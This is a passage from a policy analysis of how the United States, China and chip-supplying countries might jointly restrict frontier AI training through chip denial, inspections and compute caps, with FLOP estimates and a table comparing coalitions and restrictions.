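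MIRI concedes that the threat may not seem as clear or external as an invading army. The comparison is also weak because either the United States or China might hope to build superintelligence in secret and use it against the other, whereas Stalin couldn't secretly build a German army and use it against Britain after the war. The two governments would therefore need to inspect each other far more closely than the wartime allies did.

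Chinese consent would give the coalition things it can't get by withholding supplies. Inspectors could count the chips already in China, check whether data centers were training or running models, and interview researchers. China could also stop Huawei from selling to other countries. Huawei can barely meet Chinese demand now, but if it makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and China hasn't joined the coalition, China could supply any country that the coalition had cut off. The suppliers' control over the rest of the world may therefore weaken in a few years unless China joins.

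Supplier control would also work better against the remaining countries, because they have far fewer chips than China and can't make their own. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls keep most of the chips in a few places, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is essential. Trump has said he won't allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ. If he enforced this, fewer host countries would have to join, though it would conflict with the plans for Abu Dhabi.

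As a rough example, suppose the G7 countries other than the United States stayed outside the coalition, and it denied them new chips. Based on a 2025 estimate of the chips they have, they could do a training run of about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improved 3- to 10-fold a year, they would need between 1.3 and 2.6 years to match what a run of 10²⁷ FLOP can do today. This is consistent with Scher and colleagues' expectation that a halt by only the United States and China would last a couple of years.

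These countries would take much longer to reach a more distant capability that required 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. The same calculation gives 3.9 to 8.1 years, compared with 2.0 to 4.2 years for China if it also got no new chips. Chinese consent would therefore roughly double the delay from denying chips. The 2025 estimate is probably too low by now, but even four times as many chips would shorten the wait by only 7 to 15 months.

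The countries that make the chips could resist a US-China agreement. The Netherlands already objects to rules Washington imposes on it, and might object more to rules Washington had negotiated with Beijing. The United States could probably use its jurisdiction to keep suppliers compliant at first, but giving them seats on the council would make them less likely to undermine the agreement.

### Four groups and three restrictions

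The table assumes that chip stocks are at their late-2026 levels and that the United States uses its export controls in every case. "Large enough" means that no outsider could break the restriction at the start.

| Group | Cap at 10²⁷ FLOP | Halt at 10²⁴ FLOP | Tool-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Too small: China could do a run about four times the cap | Too small: many countries could break it | Too small: Chinese developers publish most of the best open models |
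| Supplier coalition | Too small for the same reason, though its denial of chips would be harder to reverse | Too small: China could do a run about 4,000 times the limit | Too small: it can't stop Chinese releases |
| United States and China | Large enough for now, if host countries join before they have about 290,000 H100-equivalents they can use together | Too small: any country with about 1,450 chips could break it | Large enough only until a developer elsewhere releases a good enough open model |
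| Supplier coalition with China | Large enough, and more durable because the suppliers' own laws support it | Too small without nearly every country that has a commercial AI data center, but best placed to bring them in | Large enough only until such a release; after that, enforcement has to reach users everywhere |
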